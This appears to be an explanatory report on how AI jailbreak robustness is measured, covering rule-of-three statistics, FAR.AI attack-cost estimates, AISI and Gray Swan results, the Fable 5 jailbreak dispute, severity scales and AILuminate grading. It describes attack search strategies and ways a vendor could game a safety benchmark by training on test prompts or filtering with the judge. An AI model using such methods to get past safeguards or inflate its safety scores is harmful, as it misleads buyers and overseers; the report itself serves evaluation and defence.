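Companies sometimes report that no attack succeeded. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how high the true success rate could still be. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still produce no successes at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*. This is the upper bound at 95% confidence, and statisticians call the 3/*n* approximation the rule of three.

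After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. After 520, the size of the widely used AdvBench test, it could be as high as 0.57%. Such a result is useful evidence about common failures but weak evidence about rare ones, because a system that fails once in 1,000 trials would pass a 520-trial test 59% of the time. Keeping that chance below 5% would take about 3,000 trials, or about 300,000 for a system that fails once in 100,000.

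If one vendor reports no successes in 100 trials and another reports none in 1,000, the 95% upper bounds on their attack success rates are about 3% and 0.3%. The second bound is lower because that vendor ran more trials, and its system isn't necessarily more robust. Small differences in the number of successes are also hard to interpret. If two equally robust systems each face 300 trials and three attacks succeed in total, all three successes will be against the same system about a quarter of the time.

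Comparing two systems' failure rates takes more trials than setting an upper limit on one system's rate. If one system fails 0.5% of the time and another fails 1%, a tester needs about 3,700 trials on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kaur audited eight public test suites, and none was that large. A tester would detect the difference 23% of the time with AdvBench and 59% of the time with the largest suite, a multiple-choice test with 2,100 questions. These figures depend on the assumed failure rates, and the suites don't all measure the same thing.

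The bounds also assume independent trials, but test requests often come in families of near-copies. If a family has *m* requests and their results have a correlation of *ρ*, the usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 requests are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. The Canadian audit's 60 attacks per product covered only ten goals, so its margins of error are probably wider than they would be if the attacks were independent. When an expert sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, the whole exchange counts as one trial.

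A failed attack campaign is also weak evidence of safety if the attackers were weak, or if their success depends little on how safe the system is. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine (0.90 / 0.10). If it would instead have broken 85% of the safe systems, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5 (0.15 / 0.10). A laboratory can estimate how often a campaign breaks unsafe systems by running it against a model known to be vulnerable, but almost none publish the result.

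The bound applies only to requests like those in the test. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) reworded harmful requests from MLCommons' AILuminate, and the attack success rate across 31 models rose from 3.84% to about 55%.

Company reports have often left out the numbers needed for these calculations. Kaur reviewed nine of them, published between 2023 and 2025, and found exact counts of both failures and trials for only one harm rate. None reported how strongly results were correlated. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic stated that 4 of 328 requests produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The company generated five responses to each request but didn't publish how many of the 1,640 were harmful. That rate would be closer to what a user experiences.

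### What two reports must share

Readers can repair some mismatches afterwards. If both testers kept the responses, someone can score them again with one judge, and known judge errors can be corrected with the formula above. Different goals, or different numbers of tries, usually require a new test. Before anyone sets two attack success rates side by side, the reports should meet these requirements:

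1. Each report names the exact model, filters, settings and access route, and the testers reached both systems by comparable routes.
2. Both use the same written success criterion, which specifies whether a response has to be usable or only has to comply.
3. Both use the same goals, or samples from the same range of goals, and someone has checked that complying with each one would meet the criterion.
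4. The attackers had the same knowledge, access and tools, and the same opportunity to adapt to each system. Equal numbers of tries don't guarantee equal effort, since some attacks cost far more per try.
5. Both allow the same number of tries and attack settings per goal, stop under the same rule, and combine the results in the same way.
6. Both include a baseline in which the unmodified requests get as many tries as the attacks.
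7. Both use the same version of the judge, with the same instructions and cutoff, and give its true and false positive rates for each system, based on responses that people have checked.
8. Both give the number of successes and the number of trials, explain what counts as one trial and which trials are related, and state the margin of error.

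## Can robustness be rated by an attacker's effort and the severity of a break?

An attacker's effort can separate weak systems from strong ones, but the published measures can't yet rank the strong ones. Testers measure effort in dollars, hours of expert work or number of attempts. These figures show how hard a jailbreak is to find, but little about how much damage it could do. Severity became an urgent question in June 2026, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Companies have since proposed severity scales, but these rate individual jailbreaks rather than whole systems.

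### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the first round of tests, which FAR.AI ran in June and July 2026. They assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whatever the asker's reason, and the other half openly state a harmful aim.

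The researchers then built 1,500 attacks from a toolkit of known components. A program combined the components at random for 1,000 attacks, and one experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they tested the attacks in three rounds. To count as universal in a domain, an attack had to succeed on at least half of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least three-quarters of all 72.

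All four models faced the same attacks:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if one exists |

For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. The average cost is the money spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This average can be lower for a single domain, because an attack that works in several domains counts only once in the overall figure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports an average cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cyber alone.

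Timm and colleagues also tested three older models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 yielded no universal jailbreaks. The expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. A developer can evidently make a model more robust in one domain without improving it in others.

FAR.AI plans to test each major new model. The July results predate Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2, so the systems they describe now have successors.

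### How the price changes with the method

The $58 figure treats all 63 jailbreaks as separate finds, although some are near-copies and an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate. It imagines an attacker who tries attacks in random order, drops those that do badly in a quick check on eight requests, and tests the survivors on about 100. The cost is roughly:

price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack

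Suppose an attempt costs 3 cents, one attack in 50 is universal, and one in ten passes the quick check. The attacker makes 8 attempts with every attack and another 95 with those that pass, for an average of 17.5 per attack. Finding a universal jailbreak takes 50 × 17.5 = 875 attempts, which cost about $26. An attacker who skipped the quick check would make 103 attempts with every attack and spend about $155. The full method also raises the estimate when the successful attacks are near-copies, since there are fewer separate weaknesses to find.

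The estimates for the real models differ by similar factors:

| Model and attacker | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, with quick check | $102 | Above $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, without | $719 | Above $14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with quick check | $307 | Above $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
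| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without | $3,300 | Above $14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, either way | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

The order of the models stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the size of the quick check, the cutoff for "universal" and several other settings. Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the order of the domains depends on how the cost is calculated. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of its four breakable domains by the second method, at $206.

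Grades based on the prices are unstable too. The researchers call safeguards weak below $500, moderate up to $5,000 and strong above that. Grok's safeguards in its four breakable domains are all weak if the attacker uses the quick check and all moderate if not. Without the check, Gemini's cyber safeguards go from moderate to strong, the same grade as Fable 5's, even though the tests found ways past Gemini's. A contract that requires "strong" safeguards would also have to specify the assumed attacker.

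### What the $14,000 bound means

FAR.AI has no price for breaking Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol because it found no successful attacks to divide the cost by. Timm and colleagues instead used the rule of three to set a lower bound on an attacker's effort, which they converted into dollars. If 1,000 attacks all fail, for example, the rule puts the success rate at no more than about 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, so an attacker would need at least about 333 attempts on average to succeed.

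Doubling the number of failed attacks would roughly double the bound without making either model safer. The bound can't be used to rank the four models in biology, where it is the same for all of them, or to rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain.

It is also a bound on the average cost. In a random search with an average cost of $14,200, about 63% of attackers would succeed for less, because a few unlucky ones spend far more and raise the average. The bound covers only attacks drawn from FAR.AI's toolkit, which excludes attacks that adapt to the model's responses.

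The price has other limits even for the weaker models. It includes fees for using the model, so a vendor that halved its prices would halve its robustness score without changing its safeguards. It leaves out the work of building the toolkit, so Timm and colleagues present the dollar figures as a relative comparison for attackers who don't have it. Closing an attacker's account early also doesn't raise a vendor's score under the formula.

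The price also depends on the judge, which counts a response as a success only if it passes three automated checks. On 600 responses that people had labelled, the judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would register only about 69%, below the 75% cutoff. In biology the judge missed a third of the real successes, so even an attack that always worked might register 67%. The misses can't be quite that even, since the same judge confirmed ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. But they could partly explain why biology looks so much better defended than chemistry on Grok 4.5 and Gemini.

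The judge's miss rate is unknown for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models because people found no real successes among the 200 labelled responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The measured judge errors are far too small to explain the gap between zero and 63 universal jailbreaks, but errors of that size could easily hide a small difference between two strong models.

The judge also doesn't check whether dangerous answers are correct. It looks for specific, relevant instructions, so a confident answer with a fatal error would probably pass.

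### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published a pass mark alongside the leaderboard, called the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. To meet it, a model should not reliably give usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons under any known or easily discovered attack of the kinds in the toolkit. Timm and colleagues argue that every developer could meet this standard, because at least two already do and their defences are publicly known. They recommend defence in depth, including separate filters on requests and answers and monitoring of the model's internal signals.

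The standard is useful for excluding systems but not for choosing between those that pass. A model that fails has weaknesses that its competitors have fixed. Passing means that a model has withstood a set of common attacks, and FAR.AI doesn't certify it as secure.

It also sets no fixed dollar threshold for passing, and words such as "readily" and "reasonable" leave room for dispute. A developer could question whether a jailbreak that costs $5,000 to find is easily discovered. This ambiguity hardly matters for the models tested in July, since two broke for under $300 and two didn't break at all, but a later model might well fall in between. FAR.AI intends to add new attacks over time, so an unchanged model could meet Version 1.0 and fail the next version.

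### Hours of expert work

AISI measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies compared two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes to break and the second more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI had still broken every model it had tried.

Davies called time "a pretty rough metric". The 10-minute figure, for example, measures only how long the team took to apply a public attack it already knew, not how long someone else had spent inventing it. The same system would have taken longer to break a year earlier, before the attack existed.

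The time also varies with the domain, so a single time for a whole model would be nearly meaningless. Breaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Davies attributes the difference to companies' investment in a few dangerous areas, and found that more capable models were only slightly more robust in general. A buyer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be hard to misuse.

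Hours from different testers are harder still to compare. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak of a new defence in 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security. AISI developed a stronger attack method the following month and broke OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. The nearly 300-fold difference in hours doesn't measure relative robustness, because the 1,700 hours combine many people's time, and the attackers and their methods also differed.

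### The chance of a break per attempt

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public attack contests, measures how often a single attempt succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models in its tests of chemical and biological misuse, which include attacks made in one message and attacks spread over a conversation. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Three of the newest results, from November 2026, are:

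| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If every attempt were equally and independently likely to succeed, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one break in biology after about 24 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 on Gemini 4 Neon. Some attacks probably work often and others never do, so these numbers are only a rough guide. A break here means one success, which is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak. An attack could succeed on 3% of requests and still be far below FAR.AI's 75%.

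Unlike FAR.AI's price, this measure can distinguish between strong systems. Universal jailbreaks are so rare on these systems that most tests find none, but single breaks are common enough to count.

A model's break rate still depends on who attacks it. In Gray Swan's contest of 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on models whose names they didn't know. About a quarter of them, 1,179 people, broke a model. Break rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. All of these rates would presumably have been higher with fewer beginners, so they can't be compared with rates from another contest.

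### Do the measures agree?

FAR.AI puts Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google, and Google ahead of SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. Gray Swan's November results also put OpenAI ahead of Google, though on later models and only for chemical and biological weapons. Davies reported that the latest models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours to break, but did not say which company's model took how long. These sources agree where they overlap, but the overlap is small.

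The order may not hold for less extreme harms. In the Canadian audit of everyday online harms, attacks on OpenAI's and Google's APIs each succeeded 62% of the time. That would fit Davies' observation that companies concentrate their defences on a few domains.

The leaderboard and AISI's results differ sharply for the strongest systems. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI quickly jailbroke all three product lines. Besides the six-hour result for GPT-5.5, AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long tasks with software tools within days, according to Anthropic's model documentation, cited by CNAS. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's documentation, AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of its testing up to the launch, some of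 them within hours.

These results are compatible. AISI's experts can adapt an attack as they go, whereas FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance. For GPT-5.6, AISI also had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning it knew or could see more about the safeguards than an ordinary customer. And companies usually fix what AISI reports, so FAR.AI may have tested better defences. Together, the results suggest that in July common attacks on Fable 5 failed and a well-equipped expert team needed hours or days to break it. A reader might have thought Fable 5 unbreakable from the leaderboard alone, or no better than Grok from AISI's result alone.

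The three measures apply to different attackers: FAR.AI's price to someone with a ready-made toolkit and little skill, AISI's hours to specialists, and Gray Swan's contest rates to a mixed crowd. They can't be converted into one another because a dollar of API fees doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of an expert's time.

### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

None of these measures would have settled the dispute behind the June 2026 export controls. Within days of Fable 5's release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it and could apparently extract information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable the model, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using it. Anthropic then suspended it for everyone. CNAS describes the ban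 as the government's first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

Anthropic called the event "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had received only "verbal evidence", while the administration stressed that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it. Anthropic's description concerned how many tasks the jailbreak worked on, and the administration's concerned how far to believe the report. Neither covered what the jailbreak would let an attacker do that they couldn't do before. That information is needed to judge severity, because a narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous if the one thing it unlocks is a serious attack, and even a credible source can report something trivial.

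CNAS published its analysis on 26 June, while the model was still offline, and proposed that the government judge future jailbreaks on four axes. Universality is the range of requests a jailbreak works on. Depth is whether it works beyond a single exchange, in conversations and long tasks. Unlocks are the dangerous abilities it releases, and diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The response would be stronger for more severe jailbreaks, ranging from a simple fix, to identity checks for users, to a shutdown.

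### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of its own scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with feedback from industry partners and the government. It also has four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score requires output at the level of a domain expert, or major help for such experts, with severe consequences if misused.
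- Breadth is the number of different targets or attack types the jailbreak works on. One that works on a single software flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the known jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the jailbreak. A public one gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets 0.

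The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level: CJS-0 (none), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is 0, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad or public it is.

Assessors may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already produced something severe, such as a critical new flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other known ones.

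The rule prevents a company from lowering an inconvenient score after the calculation, but the company can still choose low scores on the four axes beforehand. The rule also biases ratings upwards, because assessors can use their judgement to raise a score that is too low but not to lower one that is too high. For example, a secret jailbreak that greatly helps experts might get the same total as a public one that mostly helps beginners. Assessors could raise the first score but couldn't lower the second, even if they all considered it too high.

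Unlike CNAS's proposal, the CJS scale has no separate axis for depth, so a jailbreak that keeps working through a long automated task doesn't automatically score higher than one that fails after a single answer. But it separates obtaining a jailbreak from using it, two steps that CNAS largely combines under diffusion.

### Why the same behaviour can drop to zero

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would rate as severe. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because the flaw is well known and every scanner now detects it.

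A severity level therefore needs a date. Like the boundary of Anthropic's high-risk category, it can shift when a competitor releases a better model.

This baseline was central to the June dispute. Anthropic maintained that weaker models on the market could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. If so, the capability gain was about zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0, even though several companies' researchers had apparently found it within days. If Fable 5 had done something that no available tool could, the same jailbreak might have rated high. The scale would have reduced the argument to a question that someone could test by giving the same task to other public models, though it wouldn't by itself have shown who was right.

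However, it isn't clear what counts as an available tool. The draft mentions scanners, public attack frameworks and comparable resources. If a competitor's model has the same ability, its safeguards can be broken for $24, and assessors count it as an available tool, then one vendor's weak safeguards lower the severity of jailbreaks at every other vendor. That would accurately reflect the extra risk from one more jailbreak, since attackers can use the weakest system anyway. But companies could then point to each other's failures, and the level would be a poor measure of how well any of them had protected its own product.

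### What scores for software flaws can teach

The closest precedent is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. It sorts scores into none, low, medium, high and critical, the same five labels the CJS scale uses. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal to two decades of experience with CVSS and two later systems, EPSS and SSVC.

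A CVSS base score is calculated with a published formula from the answers to fixed questions, such as whether an attacker needs a login and whether the flaw exposes confidential data. Analysts publish the answers in a short code next to the score, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate. CJS levels would benefit from the same practice, because a powerful jailbreak that is secret and a weak one that is public could both be rated CJS-2.

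The base score describes the flaw itself and is meant to stay constant. Log4Shell received the maximum of 10 in 2021 and still has it. One system rates the flaw and the other rates a model's help in finding it, but the contrast between a fixed score and a moving baseline still matters to anyone comparing vendors over several years. A fixed score allows that comparison but gradually stops reflecting the actual danger, while a score with a moving baseline keeps up with the danger but can't be compared directly from year to year.

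EPSS (the Exploit Prediction Scoring System) estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, and SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) uses a series of questions to help an organisation decide what to do, such as whether to fix the flaw at once. Security teams developed these because a severe flaw is not necessarily a likely target, and neither severity nor likelihood alone determines the right response. The CJS scale adds the two together. Its capability gain and breadth scores concern the damage, while ease of weaponization and discoverability concern how soon it might happen. Two separate numbers would be more useful to a government choosing between watching a dangerous but secret jailbreak and acting against a mild one that was spreading.

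Researchers can usually keep a copy of flawed software and reproduce the fault for years, but a jailbreak of a hosted model may stop working the next day because the company has changed a filter. Outsiders then have no way to check the rating.

### Who does the grading?

When developers apply a severity scale themselves, they judge reports about their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers who find jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them, although companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They want a disclosure system like the one cybersecurity built decades ago. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds and reports jailbreaks, so the article presents the researchers' perspective.

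Anthropic takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform where outside researchers submit security flaws, and has invited criticism of the draft scale. Publishing a scale also constrains a company somewhat, because the researcher can calculate a level independently and ask the company to explain any difference. The developer is often best placed to judge, since it can see the safeguards' internal records and may know whether anyone else has used the same jailbreak. But the company still has a conflict of interest, especially in scoring capability gain, where one disputed score can reduce the whole rating to zero.

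*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system for grading jailbreaks in November 2026. The system grades them on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The clearest change is that the proposal now comes from an industry body instead of one company.

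That makes it harder for a single developer to bend the definitions, but it doesn't make the graders independent. The Frontier Model Forum described itself in June as an industry-supported nonprofit with six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members include both the company whose model was at issue in June and the company whose researchers reported the jailbreak. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break in FAR.AI's tests, was not listed as a member.

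CNAS proposes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, rate their severity and decide when to disclose them. The agencies would also try each jailbreak on other companies' models. Giving this work to the government would remove the developer's conflict of interest, although the June episode suggests that officials can also act before anyone has settled the facts.

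Assessors could compare vendors, which a severity scale alone does not do, by trying each jailbreak on every model. Counting each vendor's high-severity jailbreaks doesn't work, because a company that pays researchers to find them will receive more reports than one that ignores researchers. The shared test could also mislead, because an attack developed on Fable 5 exploits that model's particular weaknesses and may fail on another system for reasons unrelated to the quality of that system's safeguards. The assessors would need jailbreaks discovered on each vendor's model, in similar numbers and with similar effort, or the most closely studied system would look the least safe.

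## How do benchmarks turn test results into safety grades?

A benchmark turns test results into a safety grade by counting harmful responses and checking which band the total falls into. The limits of each band can be fixed or depend on how other systems do on the same test. AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark covering twelve hazards, uses a fixed limit for its top grade and compares systems with a reference for the other four.

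### From 12,000 prompts to one word

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe how version 1.0 produces a grade:

1. MLCommons sends the system 12,000 hidden prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. They imitate malicious or vulnerable users, some of whom ask plainly while others know a little about safeguards and offer a misleading excuse.
2. An ensemble of judge models labels each response as violating or not. MLCommons uses several models because a single one might favour its own developer's systems.
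3. The percentage of violating responses is the system's score, *S*.
4. MLCommons divides *S* by the score of a reference system to get the ratio *S*\*.
5. The cut scores convert the result into a grade.

| Grade | Requirement | Violations allowed if the reference scores 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | *S* ≤ 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | *S*\* ≤ 0.5 | Up to 1% |
| Good | 0.5 < *S*\* < 1.5 | Between 1% and 3% |
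| Fair | 1.5 ≤ *S*\* < 3 | From 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | *S*\* ≥ 3 | 6% or more |

The reference combines the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, and uses the worse of their scores. A large commercial system can therefore get a grade of Good by doing about as well as a small model that anyone can download.

The overall grade gives every violation the same weight, so instructions for a nerve agent count as much as financial advice without a disclaimer. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, which helps buyers who care more about some hazards than others. These grades are based on the prompt's category, so if a prompt about defamation leads to an answer that helps with fraud, the violation counts under defamation.

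MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives 15 English results, all for systems from 2024:

| Grade | Systems |
|---|---|
| Excellent | None |
| Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9b, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8b, Phi 3.5 Mini, Ministral 8B with moderation, Mistral Large with moderation |
| Fair | Ministral 8B, Mistral Large |
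| Poor | OLMo 7b |

Both Mistral models rose from Fair to Good when MLCommons tested them with a filter on their output. MLCommons included OLMo, an older model with less safety training, as a control to show how hard the test was.

These grades are of little use to someone choosing a product in December 2026. In June MLCommons still listed version 1.0 as its current safety benchmark, although an earlier FAQ called the edition with French prompts version 1.1. The French results cover only three systems. Another three, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, met the conditions for inclusion, but MLCommons left them out because the vendors prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit their results. If vendors can withdraw, the published grades may make the market look safer than it is.

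### Why Excellent is so hard to reach

To be graded Excellent, a system can have violations in at most 0.1% of 12,000 responses, or 12. If a system never gave a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flagged 0.5% of its responses, it would be charged with about 60 violations, five times the limit, and would be graded Very Good at best.

Even if the judge wrongly flagged only 0.1% of responses on average, a perfect system would miss the Excellent grade about 42% of the time, because the number of false alarms varies by chance. For that system to earn the grade 95% of the time, the judge could wrongly flag no more than about one response in 1,560 on average.

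Ghosh and colleagues designed the real judge to miss as few violations as possible, and they acknowledge that it raises many false alarms as a result. That is a reasonable choice for catching rare violations, but it means that whether a system gets the top grade may depend more on the judge's false alarms than on the system's behavior. People could check the flagged responses by hand, which would be quick for a system with only 60.

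False alarms affect the other grades less, since the same judge also scores the reference, but they still pull systems towards Good. Suppose the reference's true violation rate is 1%, and the judge catches every violation but also flags 2% of harmless responses. The reference then scores about 3%. A system with a true rate of 4% scores 5.9%, so its ratio to the reference falls from 4 to about 2 and its grade rises from Poor to Fair. A system with a true rate of 0.25% scores 2.2%, so its ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.75 and its grade drops from Very Good to Good.

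Chance can also affect a grade. If a system has 180 violations and the reference has 120, the ratio is 1.5, but its margin of error runs from roughly 1.2 to 1.9, which covers both Good and Fair. With 15 violations against 10 on a single hazard, the ratio is still 1.5, but the margin runs from about 0.7 to 3.3, which covers grades from Good to Poor.

### When the reference ages

A system's relative grade can change even if the system stays the same. If a system scores 1.2% and the reference scores 2%, the ratio is 0.6 and the system is graded Good. If better small models lower the reference to 0.6% two years later, the same system has a ratio of 2 and is graded Fair.

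MLCommons expects the reference to improve and sees this as a way to raise expectations over time. If the reference were frozen instead, most new systems might eventually get the same grade. For example, against a reference frozen at the old violation rate of 2%, systems that score 0.9% and 0.2% would both be graded Very Good, although the first has more than four times as many violations.

The fixed limit for Excellent also conflicts with the limits that depend on the reference's score. Once that score falls to 0.2%, half of it is 0.1%, which is already the limit for Excellent, so no range is left for Very Good. If the reference's score fell to 0.03%, a system that scored 0.1% would meet the requirements for both Excellent and Poor.

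A contract that requires "at least Good" therefore has to specify the benchmark version and the reference. How safe a Good system is remains unclear, because MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes the grade in one answer as a competitive level of safety and in another as the minimum acceptable level. A buyer could avoid the changing reference by using absolute rates, such as Gray Swan's chance that an attempt breaks the model, but would then have to decide what rate is good enough.

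### Keeping systems from learning the test

A developer can raise a grade by training a model on the test prompts. MLCommons has a practice set for developers and a secret official set, each with 12,000 prompts. It drew both from the same pool, so a system's scores should be about the same on each. If a system scores 0.5% on the practice set and 2% on the official one, its developer has probably trained on the practice prompts, deliberately or not. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve that it can rotate into the official set.

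The judge is also secret. A vendor that ran the same judge as a filter could block every response the benchmark would count against its system and get a perfect score without the system being perfectly safe. MLCommons discourages developers from tuning a system to selectively refuse the benchmark's topics, and it can permanently ban systems that break its rules.

These measures can't keep the prompts entirely secret. To test a commercial system, MLCommons has to send the prompts to a server that the vendor or a hosting company runs, and it warns that prompts recorded there can easily end up in training data.

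A system can also get a high grade without cheating if it refuses everything, because AILuminate doesn't test usefulness. MLCommons considers such a system possible but unusual, though Kimi K2.6 came close to refusing all of RefusalBench's protein-design requests.

### The drop under attack

AILuminate's safety grades describe users with at most a basic knowledge of safeguards. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted to a particular model would get far more violations. MLCommons' Jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, covers part of this gap. It first measures a baseline, then applies publicly known jailbreaks and scores the responses again. MLCommons calls the difference the Resilience Gap:

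Gap = violation rate under attack − baseline violation rate

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports results for 39 unnamed systems. Under attack, 35 fell below their baseline grade, 29 by one grade and six by two. None did better than Good. MLCommons also reports that no system's jailbreak score matched its safety rating, so the four that kept their grades presumably got worse too, but not by enough to drop a grade.

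The cut scores are 0.1%, 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which implies a reference rate of about 15.4%. A system can thus give violating answers to more than a fifth of the prompts and still be graded Good. Good is defined by the same ratio to the reference rate as on the safety benchmark, so the violation rate it allows depends on the reference.

The size of the drop can be misleading on its own, as two invented systems show:

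| | Baseline | Under attack | Gap | Safe responses lost | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2% | 20% | 18 points | 18% | Very Good to Good |
| System B | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 25% | Poor to Poor |

System B has the smaller gap only because it already gave violating answers to 60% of the prompts at baseline, which limited its gap to 40 points. Under attack, a larger share of its safe responses became violations than of System A's. Its grade stayed the same because Poor is the lowest grade. A gap is useful only alongside the baseline rate, and a buyer worried about attackers should look first at the violation rate under attack.

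Known jailbreaks also become outdated as vendors fix them. In a side study for AILuminate, the testing company PRISM Eval refined prompts automatically and raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one system often did worse on others. A fixed set of attacks may therefore rank systems by which old attacks their developers happened to fix.

MLCommons had planned to release version 1.0 of the Jailbreak benchmark in the first quarter of 2026. In February it published a classification of attacks and a method for building tests from it, but described this as "not a Benchmark release" (MLCommons, 2026). In June the benchmark was still a draft of version 0.5.

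### How examinations compare different versions

A benchmark eventually needs new prompts, because the old ones leak or become too easy, but its grades have to stay comparable. Examination boards have the same problem, since they can't reuse last year's questions. They solve it by equating, which adjusts scores for differences in difficulty between versions of a test.

One common method for comparing scores from two versions of a test is to include the same questions, called anchor items, in both. Suppose System A answered 97% of prompts safely on the 2025 version of a safety test, and System B answered 98% safely on the 2026 version. On the 500 anchor items, A scored 96% and B scored 91%. B is probably less safe, and it scored higher overall because the 2026 version was easier.

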